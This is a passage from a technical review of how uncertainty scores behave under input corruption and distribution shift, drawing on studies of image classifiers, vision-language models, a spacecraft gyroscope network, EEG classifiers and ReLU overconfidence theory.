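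Their most informative experiment varied the depth network instead of the noise. They trained four depth networks, each with a different alteration added to its training photographs: mirroring, colour changes, blur or conversion to grey. One uncertainty network, trained only on unaltered photographs, then scored all four. It received the clean photograph and the depth network's prediction for the altered version, so any warning had to come from the prediction.

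For each of the four depth networks, the uncertainty network was worst at detecting the alteration that the depth network had trained with. The AUROC generally rose with the depth network's error. A model-agnostic novelty score would have given the same result for all four, because the photographs were the same. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a score can follow the errors of a particular model, at least on this dataset. The uncertainty network misjudged the size of the new depth networks' errors, so its estimates were useful only for comparing predictions.

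Estimating the size of errors accurately can even conflict with ranking them correctly. When Bramlage and Curio gave the uncertainty network more of the original training data, its calibration improved, but its rank correlation with the error fell, and it became worse at identifying the worst predictions.

### Tests that only detect the corruption

*Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) compares uncertainty scores for a ResNet-56 in the broadest recent test on CIFAR-10-C, which covers all 15 corruptions at all five severities. Its AUROC measures how well each score separates corrupted images from clean ones, regardless of whether the model classifies them correctly.

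Their scores come from conformal prediction, a method that replaces a single answer with a set of plausible labels. It starts with $n$ labelled images kept out of training. Let $s(x,y)$ be 1 minus the probability the network gives to label $y$ for image $x$, and let $s_i$ be the same quantity for the true label of the $i$-th held-out image. Each candidate label gets a p-value,

$$\pi_x(y) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x,y)\}}{n+1},$$

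which is small if the label fits the image worse than true labels usually do. For a chosen error level $\alpha$, the prediction set contains every label with a p-value above $\alpha$. If new images resemble the held-out ones, the set misses the true label at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time.

The number of labels in the set is a common uncertainty score, but it ignores how far each p-value is from the error level. Suppose two images each have three possible labels, with p-values of 1, 0.3 and 0.1 for the first image and 1, 0.9 and 0.1 for the second. At an error level of 0.2, both sets contain two labels, although the second-highest p-value is much higher for the second image. Chau and colleagues instead average the logarithm of the set size over all error levels. With base-2 logarithms, this gives 0.36 for the first image and 0.96 for the second.

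| Score | AUROC, corrupted against clean |
|---|---|
| Average log set size | 0.689 |
| Entropy of the network's probabilities | 0.686 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.686 |
| Set size at a 1% error level | 0.653 |
| Set size at a 5% error level | 0.516 |
| Set size at a 10% error level | 0.500 |

The new score is barely better than plain softmax probability. The sizes of individual sets do much worse, because many images tie. At the 10% level, set size performs exactly at chance. Chau and colleagues replace empty sets with the single best label, and a network that is accurate enough on clean images can meet a 10% error limit with one label per image. Every set then has the same size, however corrupted the image is.

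An AUROC of 0.69 may look poor, but a perfect error detector could score even lower. Suppose a score is 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one. If the network's error rate is $e_0$ on clean images and $e_1$ on corrupted ones, and ties count as half, the score's AUROC for detecting the corruption is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(e_1 - e_0).$$

With the error rates of Sarhangzadeh and colleagues' ensemble, this gives an AUROC of 0.55 at severity 1 and 0.90 at severity 5. A score with an AUROC of 0.8 at severity 1 would detect novelty better than this perfect error detector, but only by flagging many images that the network still classifies correctly. A high AUROC under mild corruption is therefore not evidence that a score predicts errors.

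*GEM-FI* (Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò, 2026) also reports how detection changes with severity. Its networks output a distribution over class probabilities in a single run and lower their confidence when an image's features are unusual. On average across 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10, corrupted images became easier to tell from clean ones as severity increased. Mohammed and colleagues explain that uncertainty need not rise under mild corruption, because a network can still extract enough evidence for the right class. This is sensible behaviour for a score that tracks error, and a weakness only if the aim is to detect corruption.

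Their results also show that methods that detect new classes well may not detect corruption well. Their full model separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an area under the precision–recall curve of 92.6, compared with 85.5 for an earlier method that uses feature density. On corrupted images at severity 2, the best of their three models reached only 59.4 and the best of four older methods reached 63.2. Chance is about 50.

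Sarhangzadeh and colleagues measured both detection and error prediction on another task, so the two can be compared directly. Their networks marked roads in aerial photographs, blood vessels in retinal photographs, and structures in microscope images of brain tissue. The table gives the linear correlation between uncertainty and error on familiar images, and the AUROC for detecting images of the same kind from a different collection.

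| Images | Correlation with error | AUROC for the new collection |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Retinal vessels | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Brain tissue | 0.43 | 0.95 |

On roads, uncertainty tracked the errors well but hardly separated the two collections, which look much alike. On brain tissue, it separated the collections well but tracked the errors poorly. The correlations depend partly on how common errors are in each dataset, so their exact order means little. Still, uncertainty tracked the errors least well on brain tissue, the task where a reader who saw only the last column would think it most useful.

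Chau and colleagues also tested error prediction by rejecting uncertain images and measuring accuracy on the rest. These tests used other datasets, with no shift between the held-out images and the test images. With p-values computed as above, the average log set size beat softmax on two of the four main datasets, by about 1.1 and 1.2 percentage points. With three other ways of computing the p-values, softmax had better average results than all five of their new scores under every condition they tried. Softmax confidence remains a strong baseline for finding errors, as it was in the older benchmarks.

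### Uncertainty that grows faster than the error

A spacecraft works out which way it is pointing partly from a gyroscope, which measures how fast the spacecraft rotates. Small errors in the gyroscope's readings add up, and they reached about 30 degrees after a little over three hours in the simulated flights in *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (De Lucas Alvarez, Laux and colleagues, 2026). De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues trained a network to correct the readings, using one second of data from the gyroscope and from two star trackers, cameras that find the spacecraft's orientation from the stars. On unperturbed data, the correction reduced the average error by 91%.

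For each correction, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which represents aleatoric uncertainty. Disagreement among five such networks represents epistemic uncertainty. The researchers then perturbed the simulated readings at three strengths. They added noise, vibration, a constant bias and a slow drift, and froze the star trackers' readings for up to 2, 5 or 15 seconds.

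Both kinds of uncertainty rose as the perturbations got stronger. The values of $\sigma$ for perturbed and unperturbed data overlapped considerably, while the ensemble's disagreement separated the two much more clearly. De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues conclude that disagreement is better suited to detecting abnormal conditions, and their results support this for the perturbations they tested.

Whether the uncertainty followed the error is a separate matter, which they examined by dividing each error by the predicted standard deviation:

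$$z = \frac{y - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

If $\sigma$ has the right size, about 68% of the values of $z$ lie between −1 and 1, and about 95% between −2 and 2. On unperturbed data, the shares were 63.8% and 94.8%. As the perturbations became stronger, $z$ clustered more tightly around zero, so $\sigma$ grew faster than the errors. For example, if the errors grew by 20% while $\sigma$ doubled, a typical $z$ would shrink to 0.6 times its old value. A monitor that rejected corrections with a large $\sigma$ would then discard many that were still nearly as good as before.

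This is the opposite of what happened to the image classifiers, whose confidence fell too little. However, the result is hard to interpret because $z$ measures the errors relative to $\sigma$, not their absolute size. All the faults also grew together, so the effect of each one is unknown. Some may have been nearly harmless. The researchers estimated that the star trackers contributed almost nothing to the corrections, so frozen star-tracker readings probably did little damage.

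The targets for the perturbed data are also questionable, because De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues kept the original corrections even though a gyroscope with extra bias needs a different one. The paper is also inconsistent about training. According to one passage, the perturbed data played no part in it, but according to another, the researchers retrained the ensembles with these perturbations. If the networks had already trained on such data, their disagreement would be weaker evidence about how an ensemble reacts to unfamiliar faults.

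### Confidence that stays high when answers become wrong

In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 849 multiple-choice questions. They altered only the images, applying 19 types of corruption at five severities to make 80,655 corrupted versions. They turned each model's scores for the answer options into probabilities and computed their entropy, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means all options are equally likely.

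The table sorts the results by whether the model was right before and after the corruption.

| Clean image | Corrupted image | Share of cases | Average rise in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9% | 0.029 |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0% | 0.106 |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8% | 0.012 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2% | 0.012 |

Entropy rose most where the corruption had turned a right answer into a wrong one, as a score that tracks errors should. But across all cases, average entropy rose by only 0.03, while accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points.

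Another of their measures makes it possible to work out how confident the new wrong answers were. Sui and colleagues define the mismatch between confidence and correctness as $1-c$ if an answer with confidence $c$ is right, and as $c$ if it is wrong. When a right answer with confidence $c_0$ becomes a wrong answer with confidence $c_1$, the mismatch rises by

$$c_1 - (1 - c_0) = c_0 + c_1 - 1.$$

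The average rise in these cases was 0.679. Since $c_0$ cannot exceed 1, the average confidence in the new wrong answers was at least 67.9%. To catch most of these errors, a monitor would have to reject even fairly confident answers. Average confidence fell by only 1.9 percentage points where the model stayed right and by 0.6 points where it stayed wrong.

Monitoring a deployed system is harder than the table suggests, because the system receives only the corrupted image and can't compute how much the entropy rose from the clean version. A question that corruption makes somewhat harder may still have lower entropy than one that was hard from the start.

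Sui and colleagues started with 4,000 questions and favoured those where three small models' answers changed as the corruption became more severe, so the share of answers that became wrong is higher than it would be on ordinary questions. This selection probably doesn't explain the high confidence, since models should tend to be less confident on questions where their answers are unstable. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the effects may differ in size for the stronger models of late 2026.

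Models that lose about the same accuracy can also differ in how their uncertainty changes. Accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points for Idefics3 and 8.9 for DeepSeek-VL2-Small, but entropy changed more in the DeepSeek model. The contrast was greater between the object detectors Faster R-CNN and RT-DETRx on abstract pictures.

Some studies use "entropy" in a different sense. In *BRUCE*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) test vision-language models on chemistry and mathematics questions with images that are blurred, rotated, cropped or reduced in contrast. Their entropy measures how varied a model's answers are over the whole test set, and they count a fall as a sign of damage. If a model starts to answer "A" to every question, this entropy drops to zero, even if the model is almost completely unsure and gives "A" a probability of only 26% each time. A fall in this entropy is therefore not evidence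 that the model has become overconfident. Rehman and Shafique measure calibration separately, for models that report their confidence.

In a regression example, Bramlage and Curio tested a depth network on mirrored photographs. Mirroring barely changes an image's colours or textures, but the network had never trained on mirrored rooms. Their uncertainty network underestimated the resulting errors and separated mirrored photographs from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.97 for the ensemble. Adding blurred and recoloured photographs to the uncertainty network's training markedly improved its detection of mirrored photographs, even though none of the added ones were mirrored.

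In a related test, Bramlage and Curio added mirrored photographs to the uncertainty network's training, and its AUROC for detecting street scenes rose from about 0.6 to 0.99. Training on one alteration can therefore help with very different images, which partly addresses the concern that an error predictor works only on the shifts in its training data. However, the street scenes were an obvious change, and detecting them does not establish that the predicted errors on them were accurate.

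Some regression methods produce prediction intervals whose width cannot change when the input is perturbed. The simplest form of conformal prediction for regression takes the sizes of the errors on held-out data, finds the value that 90% of them do not exceed, and uses it as the margin on either side of every new prediction. If that margin is 30 centimetres, the interval is the prediction plus or minus 30 centimetres for both a clear photograph and a very noisy one. The width stays the same as the perturbation gets stronger, however fast the error grows.

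Chau and colleagues prove a more general version. For common forms of conformal regression, every input yields the same collection of p-values across its possible outcomes, so a score computed only from that collection cannot distinguish one input from another. Some of these methods produce intervals whose width varies with the input, but the conversion to p-values discards the width, so a score has to use it directly.

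### How far the findings agree

Average uncertainty rises with perturbation strength on almost every kind of data tested: photographs, depth estimates, gyroscope readings, recordings of speech and faces, and positions of points on the body. This is the best-supported result but the least useful for choosing a score, because a measure of input noise would rise too.

Ovadia and colleagues, Sarhangzadeh and colleagues, and Su and colleagues all found that image classifiers remain too confident as their accuracy falls. The confident wrong answers in Sui and colleagues' test suggest that vision-language models have a similar problem. Evidence for the opposite pattern, in which predicted uncertainty grows more than the error, comes mainly from the gyroscope study. The tasks may explain part of the difference. A classifier's probabilities describe a choice among fixed labels, while the gyroscope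 network outputs a separate number for the noise, and nothing limits how large that number can become on unfamiliar data.

Good performance on clean data is a poor guide to performance under perturbation. Rehman and Shafique report this for accuracy on scientific questions. In Sui and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-VL was the most accurate model on clean images, at 66.7%, but also lost the most accuracy under corruption, 11.5 percentage points. Some of this difference in losses is arithmetic, since a model that scores near chance has little accuracy to lose. Ovadia and colleagues had already found that calibration results on clean images do not carry over to corrupted ones.

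There is much less evidence on whether a score ranks individual errors correctly at a fixed perturbation strength. The ranking held steady under noise for points on the body but got worse under shift in image segmentation. The two results come from different tasks and measures, so they don't establish a general rule.

Bramlage and Curio's experiment with four depth networks is the only one here that holds the inputs fixed and changes the predictor, so it is the most direct test of whether a score follows a model's errors or the novelty of its inputs. The same design would work for classifiers. Researchers could train several networks with different corruptions in their training data, test them all on the same corrupted images, and check whether each network's score rises only where that network fails.

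## A clinical test: novelty and confidence on altered brain recordings

Most perturbation tests measure either how well a score detects an altered input or how well it predicts the resulting errors. Bomatter and Gouk measured both on the same altered electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which capture the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They compared scores computed from a classifier with scores from a separate generative model, and checked how accurate the classifier was on the recordings accepted or rejected based on each score.

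### The recordings and the alterations

One dataset, TUAB, contains hospital recordings to be classified as normal or abnormal. The other, CAUEEG, contains recordings to be classified as normal, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. For each dataset, Bomatter and Gouk trained a temporal convolutional network, which applies learned filters along the time axis. Each input was a two-second segment from 19 electrodes, measured 100 times per second, for a total of 3,800 numbers.

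The TUAB classifier classified 80.5% of unaltered segments correctly, which is typical. In *EEG-FM-Compass* (2026), a benchmark of EEG models, a small convolutional network averaged 79.8% on TUAB and a large pre-trained model called CBraMod averaged 80.0%.

They altered the test recordings in five ways:

- **Resampling** to 125, 150 or 200 measurements per second. The models assume 100, so at 200 a rhythm of 10 cycles per second looks like one of 5.
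- **Shuffling** the signals of 10%, 50% or 100% of the electrodes. At 10%, only two electrodes trade places.
- **Re-referencing.** EEG measures voltage relative to a reference, which in the training data is the average of all electrodes. The alterations use the electrode at the top of the head, a pair at the sides, or differences between pairs of electrodes.
- **High-pass filtering**, which removes activity slower than 2, 4 or 8 Hz (cycles per second).
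- **Low-pass filtering**, which removes activity faster than 45, 30 or 15 Hz.

The patient's diagnosis stays the same, so these are covariate shifts, although the strongest filters may remove some of the evidence for the diagnosis.

### How Signal in the Noise works

The best detector in the test was Signal in the Noise, a method developed on images (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026, *The Signal in the Noise*). It uses a continuous normalising flow, a generative model that turns random noise into data in small steps. To train one, researchers draw a noise vector $z$ and a real input $x$, pick a point $(1-t)z + tx$ on the line between them, and teach a network to predict the direction $x - z$ from that point. Following the predicted directions from noise creates a new input, and following them backwards from a real input recovers noise.

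If the flow is accurate, it maps a familiar EEG segment back to 3,800 numbers that look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, but the numbers from an unfamiliar segment often don't look like such draws. Signal in the Noise therefore tests the recovered noise in two ways, and a single segment provides enough numbers for both tests.

The first test checks whether the numbers have the right distribution. It sorts the $D$ numbers from smallest to largest, $z_{(1)} \le \dots \le z_{(D)}$, and computes the Anderson–Darling statistic

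$$S_{\text{AD}} = -D - \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{2i-1}{D}\Big[\ln \Phi(z_{(i)}) + \ln\big(1-\Phi(z_{(D+1-i)})\big)\Big],$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal value falls below $z$. The statistic is large if the numbers have the wrong mean, spread or shape.

The second test looks for patterns in the order of the noise values. It splits the noise into frequencies and divides the standard deviation of their power by the mean power. This ratio is about 1 for pure noise. A regular pattern raises it by concentrating the power in a few frequencies. If one frequency out of 100 has all the power, the ratio is about 10.

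The method then converts each result into a quantile, the share of familiar inputs with a lower value, and takes the larger of the two:

$$S = \max\big(\hat F_{\text{AD}}(S_{\text{AD}}),\; \hat F_{\text{CV}}(S_{\text{CV}})\big).$$

Here $S_{\text{CV}}$ is the power ratio. An input that exceeds 70% of familiar inputs on the first test and 98% on the second gets a score of 0.98.

A threshold of 0.99 on this score would reject more than 1% of familiar inputs, because each input has two chances to exceed it. If the tests were independent, the share would be $1 - 0.99^2$, or about 2%. Bomatter and colleagues correct for this by measuring how often the combined score exceeds each value on a second set of familiar inputs. A developer can thus choose a false-alarm rate without any unfamiliar data.

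They also prove a bound on the false-alarm rate, but it is loose. With 10,000 familiar inputs for calibration and a target of 1%, it guarantees only that the rate is below about 11%, with 95% confidence. The actual rate is usually much closer to the target, and was 1.5% in the EEG test.

No such guarantee covers missed detections, since unfamiliar inputs can pass both tests. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the method separated house numbers from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.105 for the plain likelihood. Its AUROC averaged 0.85 over 19 kinds of corruption but was only 0.60 for altered contrast. It also flagged some familiar images with large plain backgrounds as unfamiliar, because the flow failed to turn those areas into proper noise.

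### Which scores detected the alterations

Bomatter and Gouk compared eight scores in their main test. Four come from the classifier: softmax confidence, energy, ODIN and ASH. ODIN rescales the logits and slightly changes the input before computing the confidence, and ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer. The other four come from the flow: likelihood, typicality, Signal in the Noise and DoSE, which checks whether the likelihood and its components have usual values. An appendix adds Mahalanobis distance.

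The table gives the AUROC for separating altered TUAB segments from the originals, with the settings in the order listed above.

| Alteration | Softmax | Mahalanobis | DoSE | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.517, 0.457, 0.383 | 0.548, 0.594, 0.654 | 0.556, 0.647, 0.826 | 0.947, 0.981, 0.989 |
| Shuffling | 0.549, 0.553, 0.526 | 0.583, 0.741, 0.775 | 0.543, 0.711, 0.748 | 0.754, 0.924, 0.942 |
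| Re-referencing | 0.517, 0.587, 0.752 | 0.851, 0.794, 0.786 | 0.987, 0.973, 0.962 | 0.998, 0.997, 0.996 |
| High-pass | 0.514, 0.531, 0.446 | 0.348, 0.321, 0.285 | 0.503, 0.510, 0.544 | 0.604, 0.749, 0.872 |
| Low-pass | 0.499, 0.500, 0.511 | 0.500, 0.506, 0.541 | 0.505, 0.644, 0.974 | 0.822, 0.986, 0.990 |

Signal in the Noise was best in every case. It even detected the 45 Hz filter fairly well, although the recordings already contained nothing above 50 Hz. On CAUEEG it was again best or close to it, but DoSE was slightly ahead on re-referencing, the two stronger shuffles and the strongest low-pass filter.

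Softmax confidence was mostly near chance at detecting altered segments, and worse than chance under resampling. At 200 Hz, the resampled segments tended to get higher confidence than the originals. Mahalanobis distance had a similar problem with high-pass filtering, where it scored the altered segments as more familiar than the originals.

A generative model's plain likelihood is not enough to detect novelty. Its AUROC was 0.143 for resampling to 200 Hz and 0.016 for the 15 Hz low-pass filter, because both smooth the signal and the flow assigns high likelihood to simple signals. In the unaltered data, completely flat segments had the highest likelihoods.

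Bomatter and Gouk take the results as support for Li and colleagues' argument that classifier-based scores measure something other than whether an input is out-of-distribution. Bomatter and Gouk suggest that these scores look better on image benchmarks partly because those benchmarks consist mainly of new classes and some allow developers to train on unfamiliar images.

### Which scores predicted the errors

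On unaltered TUAB segments, the ranking of the two approaches reversed. Accuracy rose with softmax confidence, except among the most confident predictions, where it dropped. Signal in the Noise scores barely predicted accuracy over most of their range. Accuracy was noticeably lower only on the 1% of segments with the highest novelty scores, probably because the classifier had trained on few segments like them.

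Bomatter and Gouk then built a two-stage filter, and the classifier answers only for segments that pass both stages. The first stage rejects a segment if its Signal in the Noise score exceeds the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. The second uses familiar validation data to convert softmax confidence into a calibrated probability of being correct, and rejects the segment if that probability is below 60%. This filter is simpler than the best rule that Franc and colleagues derived, which adds risk and novelty together.

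They tested the filter on unaltered TUAB segments alone and on a mix that also included the same segments resampled to 200 Hz.

| Filter | Coverage, unaltered | Accuracy, unaltered | Coverage, mix | Accuracy, mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 80.5% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| Signal in the Noise | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Softmax confidence | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

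Half of the mix is resampled, so accuracy on the resampled segments must have been about 54.5%, little better than chance. The coverage figures also imply that the confidence filter accepted about 90% of these segments, a slightly higher share than of the originals. Accuracy on the accepted resampled segments was about 55%, so filtering hardly improved on answering all of them. Confidence therefore failed to detect errors here, as well as failing to detect novelty.

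Signal in the Noise let through only about 0.5% of the resampled segments. It restored accuracy to its level on unaltered data but could not raise it further, because it does little to identify which familiar segments the classifier gets wrong. The combined filter raised accuracy in both conditions.

Higher accuracy came at the cost of many rejected answers. With 10,000 original and 10,000 resampled segments, the percentages translate into roughly these numbers:

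| Filter | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal in the Noise | 4,590 | 1,910 | 5,510 |
| Softmax confidence | 1,020 | 5,480 | 1,140 |
| Both | 5,110 | 1,390 | 6,150 |

More than half of the answers that Signal in the Noise rejected were correct, and Guérin and colleagues object to this kind of false alarm. But a doctor would lose little by not receiving these answers. If the classifier recognised some resampled segments and guessed with even odds on the rest, its 54.5% accuracy means that it recognised 9% of them and got more than four in five of its correct answers by luck.

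Resampling raised the classifier's error rate from 19.5% to 45.5%, so a perfect error detector would separate resampled segments from the originals with an AUROC of only about 0.63. Signal in the Noise reached 0.989 by rejecting nearly all the resampled segments. Rejecting them works well here only because the classifier had become nearly useless on them.

The value of each stage also depends on how common altered recordings are. If 10,000 original segments arrived with only 100 resampled ones, accuracy without a filter would be 80.2%. Signal in the Noise would raise it to 80.8% and the confidence filter to 83.5%. The novelty stage would then mainly protect against a fault that could affect a whole batch, such as a machine set to the wrong sampling rate.

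### Alterations that are easy to detect but do less harm

The mismatch between novelty and error is clearer under low-pass filtering. On the dementia task, Signal in the Noise reports AUROCs of 0.822, 0.987 and 0.994 for detecting filters at 45, 30 and 15 Hz. Yet Bomatter and Gouk single out the 15 Hz filter as a case where accuracy fell less. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would probably reject most of these recordings, as it did with resampling, but prevent fewer errors and discard useful answers more often.

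Earlier experiments on TUAB measured how much a similar filter harms performance. In *Evaluating Latent Space Robustness and Uncertainty of EEG-ML Models*, Wagh, Wei and colleagues (2022) trained one network to separate normal from abnormal recordings and another to predict the patient's age. They then removed activity above 25 or 30 Hz from the test recordings, and in some cases also removed activity below 1 Hz.

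| Frequencies kept | AUROC, normal or abnormal | Average error in age |
|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 0.92 | 9.5 years |
| 0.5–30 Hz | 0.92 | 11.2 years |
| 1–30 Hz | 0.92 | 11.1 years |
| 1–25 Hz | 0.92 | 11.1 years |

The first network ranked recordings as well as before, while the second network's error grew by about 17%. In Bomatter and Gouk's test, Signal in the Noise detected the 30 Hz filter on TUAB with an AUROC of 0.986. Because this score is model-agnostic, it would produce the same warnings for both networks. Most would probably be false alarms for the first network, but for the second they would indicate a real loss of accuracy.

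The comparison is indirect because Wagh and colleagues used different networks and did not compute a novelty score. An AUROC can also stay the same while accuracy at a fixed cut-off falls, if the filter shifts all the predicted probabilities in one direction. The results are still good evidence that the task, as well as the recording, affects whether a novelty warning is a false alarm.

A score computed from the predictor might not have done better. Wagh and colleagues also estimated each network's uncertainty with MC-Dropout. For the age network, it fell slightly under the filters, from 0.50 to about 0.46, while the error rose.

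### From altered recordings to real differences

Bomatter and Gouk also tested a natural shift, from one person to another. They used EEG from nine people who had imagined moving their left or right hand, and the classifier predicted which hand it was. They trained the classifier and the novelty detectors on one person and tested them on all nine. Signal in the Noise was the only method that clearly separated the first person from the other eight. The classifier was considerably less accurate on six of those eight, so a warning would have been useful, but it was more accurate on the other two than on the first person, so a warning for them would have been a false alarm.

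Softmax confidence was highest for those two people, as it should be if it tracks the error. But it was third highest for someone on whom the classifier did worse than chance and whom most of the other methods scored as highly unfamiliar. Nine people are too few to measure how often the scores fail, but these cases show that both types can fail on unaltered recordings.

Differences between hospitals are harder to test because nobody knows which recordings should count as unfamiliar. When Bomatter and Gouk trained Signal in the Noise on CAUEEG, it separated TUAB recordings from familiar ones (AUROC 0.740). When trained on TUAB, it hardly separated CAUEEG recordings from familiar ones (AUROC below 0.55). Bomatter and Gouk suggest that the CAUEEG recordings may fall within TUAB's broader range. The classifiers for the two datasets have different tasks, so this comparison cannot show how well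 either would work at the other hospital.

Wagh and colleagues could make that check because a military hospital in Pakistan had also labelled its recordings as normal or abnormal. Their best network's AUROC fell from 0.92 on TUAB to 0.72 on these recordings. Strong noise, the most harmful of their synthetic alterations, lowered it only to 0.86. Such alterations can therefore understate the harm from a real change of hospital, which may combine new equipment, different patients and different labelling habits.

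The evidence for the two-stage filter is narrower than the evidence for detection. Bomatter and Gouk report the filter's coverage and accuracy for only one dataset and one alteration, resampling to 200 Hz, which is easy to detect and very damaging. Under the mildest high-pass filter, where Signal in the Noise had an AUROC of 0.604, the novelty stage would probably let most altered segments through. Bomatter and Gouk also used only one type of classifier. A network trained on recordings with several sampling rates might classify resampled recordings well, but a flow trained only on 100 Hz recordings would still flag them.

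## Why epistemic uncertainty can stay low while errors grow

On recordings resampled to 200 Hz, Bomatter and Gouk's classifier was little better than chance, yet its softmax confidence tended to be higher than on the originals. Ensembles and Bayesian networks are supposed to guard against such failures. Networks that fit the same training data should disagree more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, so their disagreement should rise where errors do. But training only scores a network's predictions on the training data. Elsewhere, the predictions depend on the architecture, the prior and the training procedure, and the networks can all make the same wrong prediction.

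### Confidence that grows with distance

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Multiplying one feature by a growing factor moves the input along a straight line. A straight line cannot re-enter a convex region it has left, so the input eventually stays in one region. From then on, the logits change at constant rates, and the gap between two of them usually keeps widening.

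Suppose a network classifies patients as ill or healthy from a blood value $x$. For values above 2, the logit for "ill" exceeds the logit for "healthy" by $0.5x - 2$, so

$$p(\text{ill}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.5x-2)}}.$$

The training values go up to 8, where the network predicts a probability of 0.88. A new laboratory reports the same quantity in units ten times smaller, so a patient's value of 3 is recorded as 30. The network would have predicted 0.38 for the correct value, but it predicts 0.999998 for 30. This prediction is more confident than any on the training data, even though 30 is far outside the training range.

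Ulmer and Cinà (2021) prove a more general result in *Know Your Limits*. As one feature grows, the input ends up in a region where the logits are $f(x) = Vx + a$, with one row of $V$ for each class and one column for each feature. If $V has no zero entries, the top softmax probability converges to a fixed value. If the entries in the growing feature's column also all differ, the probability of one class tends to 1. In the blood example, equal slopes for the two classes would keep the gap between their logits constant, so the probability would not change.

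The theorem extends to ensembles and to MC-Dropout, provided that the condition on $V$ holds for every network involved. The variance of the class probabilities, the entropy of the averaged prediction and the mutual information then all settle at fixed values, which need not be low. If five networks each become certain, their mutual information tends to 0 when all five choose the same class, 0.50 when they split four to one between two classes, and 0.67 when they split three to two. Once the measures have settled, they stay the same whether the input is 10 or 1,000 times too large.

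On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, Ulmer and Cinà found large open regions of constant uncertainty for a single network, MC-Dropout and an ordinary ensemble. An anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ, showed much less of this. The condition on $V$ usually held in their example, where only about 6.3% of the points plotted for one classifier had a matrix with a zero entry. They leave open whether the theorem extends to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many newer networks use. The theorem also describes a limit that photographs cannot reach, because pixel values have a maximum, so the problem is more of a concern for laboratory results and sensor readings.

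One remedy is to treat the weights as uncertain. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) shows that a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to prevent arbitrarily high confidence. Suppose the slope of 0.5 in the blood example has a standard deviation of 0.25. Far from the data, the predicted probability of "ill" approaches 1 if the slope is positive and 0 if it is negative, so the averaged probability approaches the chance that the slope is positive, 97.7%, which is still far too confident. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) attributes the remaining overconfidence to a variance that grows only with the square of the distance. It adds a Gaussian process whose variance grows with the cube, which makes the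 probabilities of the two classes approach equality far from the data.

Distance-aware networks address the problem more directly. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) defines distance-awareness as uncertainty that always increases with distance from the training inputs. The best-known example, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), divides each layer's weights by the maximum factor by which the layer can stretch an input, so the features roughly preserve distances between inputs. It then replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. According to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), SNGP matches an ensemble's calibration and OOD detection with nearly as little computation as a single network, but it does not capture the uncertainty between very different solutions that fit the data.

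Recent tests are encouraging. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) found higher entropy on unfamiliar medical images with SNGP than with an ordinary network. In the benchmark by Wizgall and colleagues, which compares estimates with a known excess risk, a version of SNGP reached a rank correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for deep kernel learning, which also puts a Gaussian process on learned features but lacks the normalisation. The comparison alone does not show how much of the difference comes from preserving distances and how much from the extra regularisation. A distance-aware score is designed to respond to novelty, so it should rise even for the correctly classified bright cat.

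A sweep that multiplies single features by factors such as 2, 10 and 100 can reveal this failure. Uncertainty levels off, or confidence dips and then climbs again, while the error keeps rising. A sweep limited to mild perturbations would miss this.

### Does more data remove uncertainty everywhere?

Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong quantity for OOD detection even when a method estimates it perfectly. With unlimited familiar data, the posterior collapses to a single set of parameters and epistemic uncertainty vanishes for every input, including unfamiliar ones. Low epistemic uncertainty therefore doesn't show that an input is familiar.

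They illustrate this by training a Bayesian last layer on the features of an ImageNet network to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the posterior contracted and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a network with no uncertainty about its weights.

The argument relies on familiar data also determining what the model predicts elsewhere, and whether they do depends on the model. In a Bayesian linear layer with two features, suppose each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the noise variance is 1. If the second feature is zero in every training example, its weight keeps a variance of 1 however many examples there are. If the second feature instead varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance of its weight falls to about 0.01 after 10,000 examples. For a new input whose second feature is 3, or 30 standard deviations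 from the average, that weight then contributes a variance of only 0.09 to the prediction, compared with 9 before training, even though no training data fell near that input.

If the relationship is also linear outside the training range, this low uncertainty is justified, because the model's predictions will be accurate there. It is misleading only if the relationship changes outside that range, in which case the model is misspecified.

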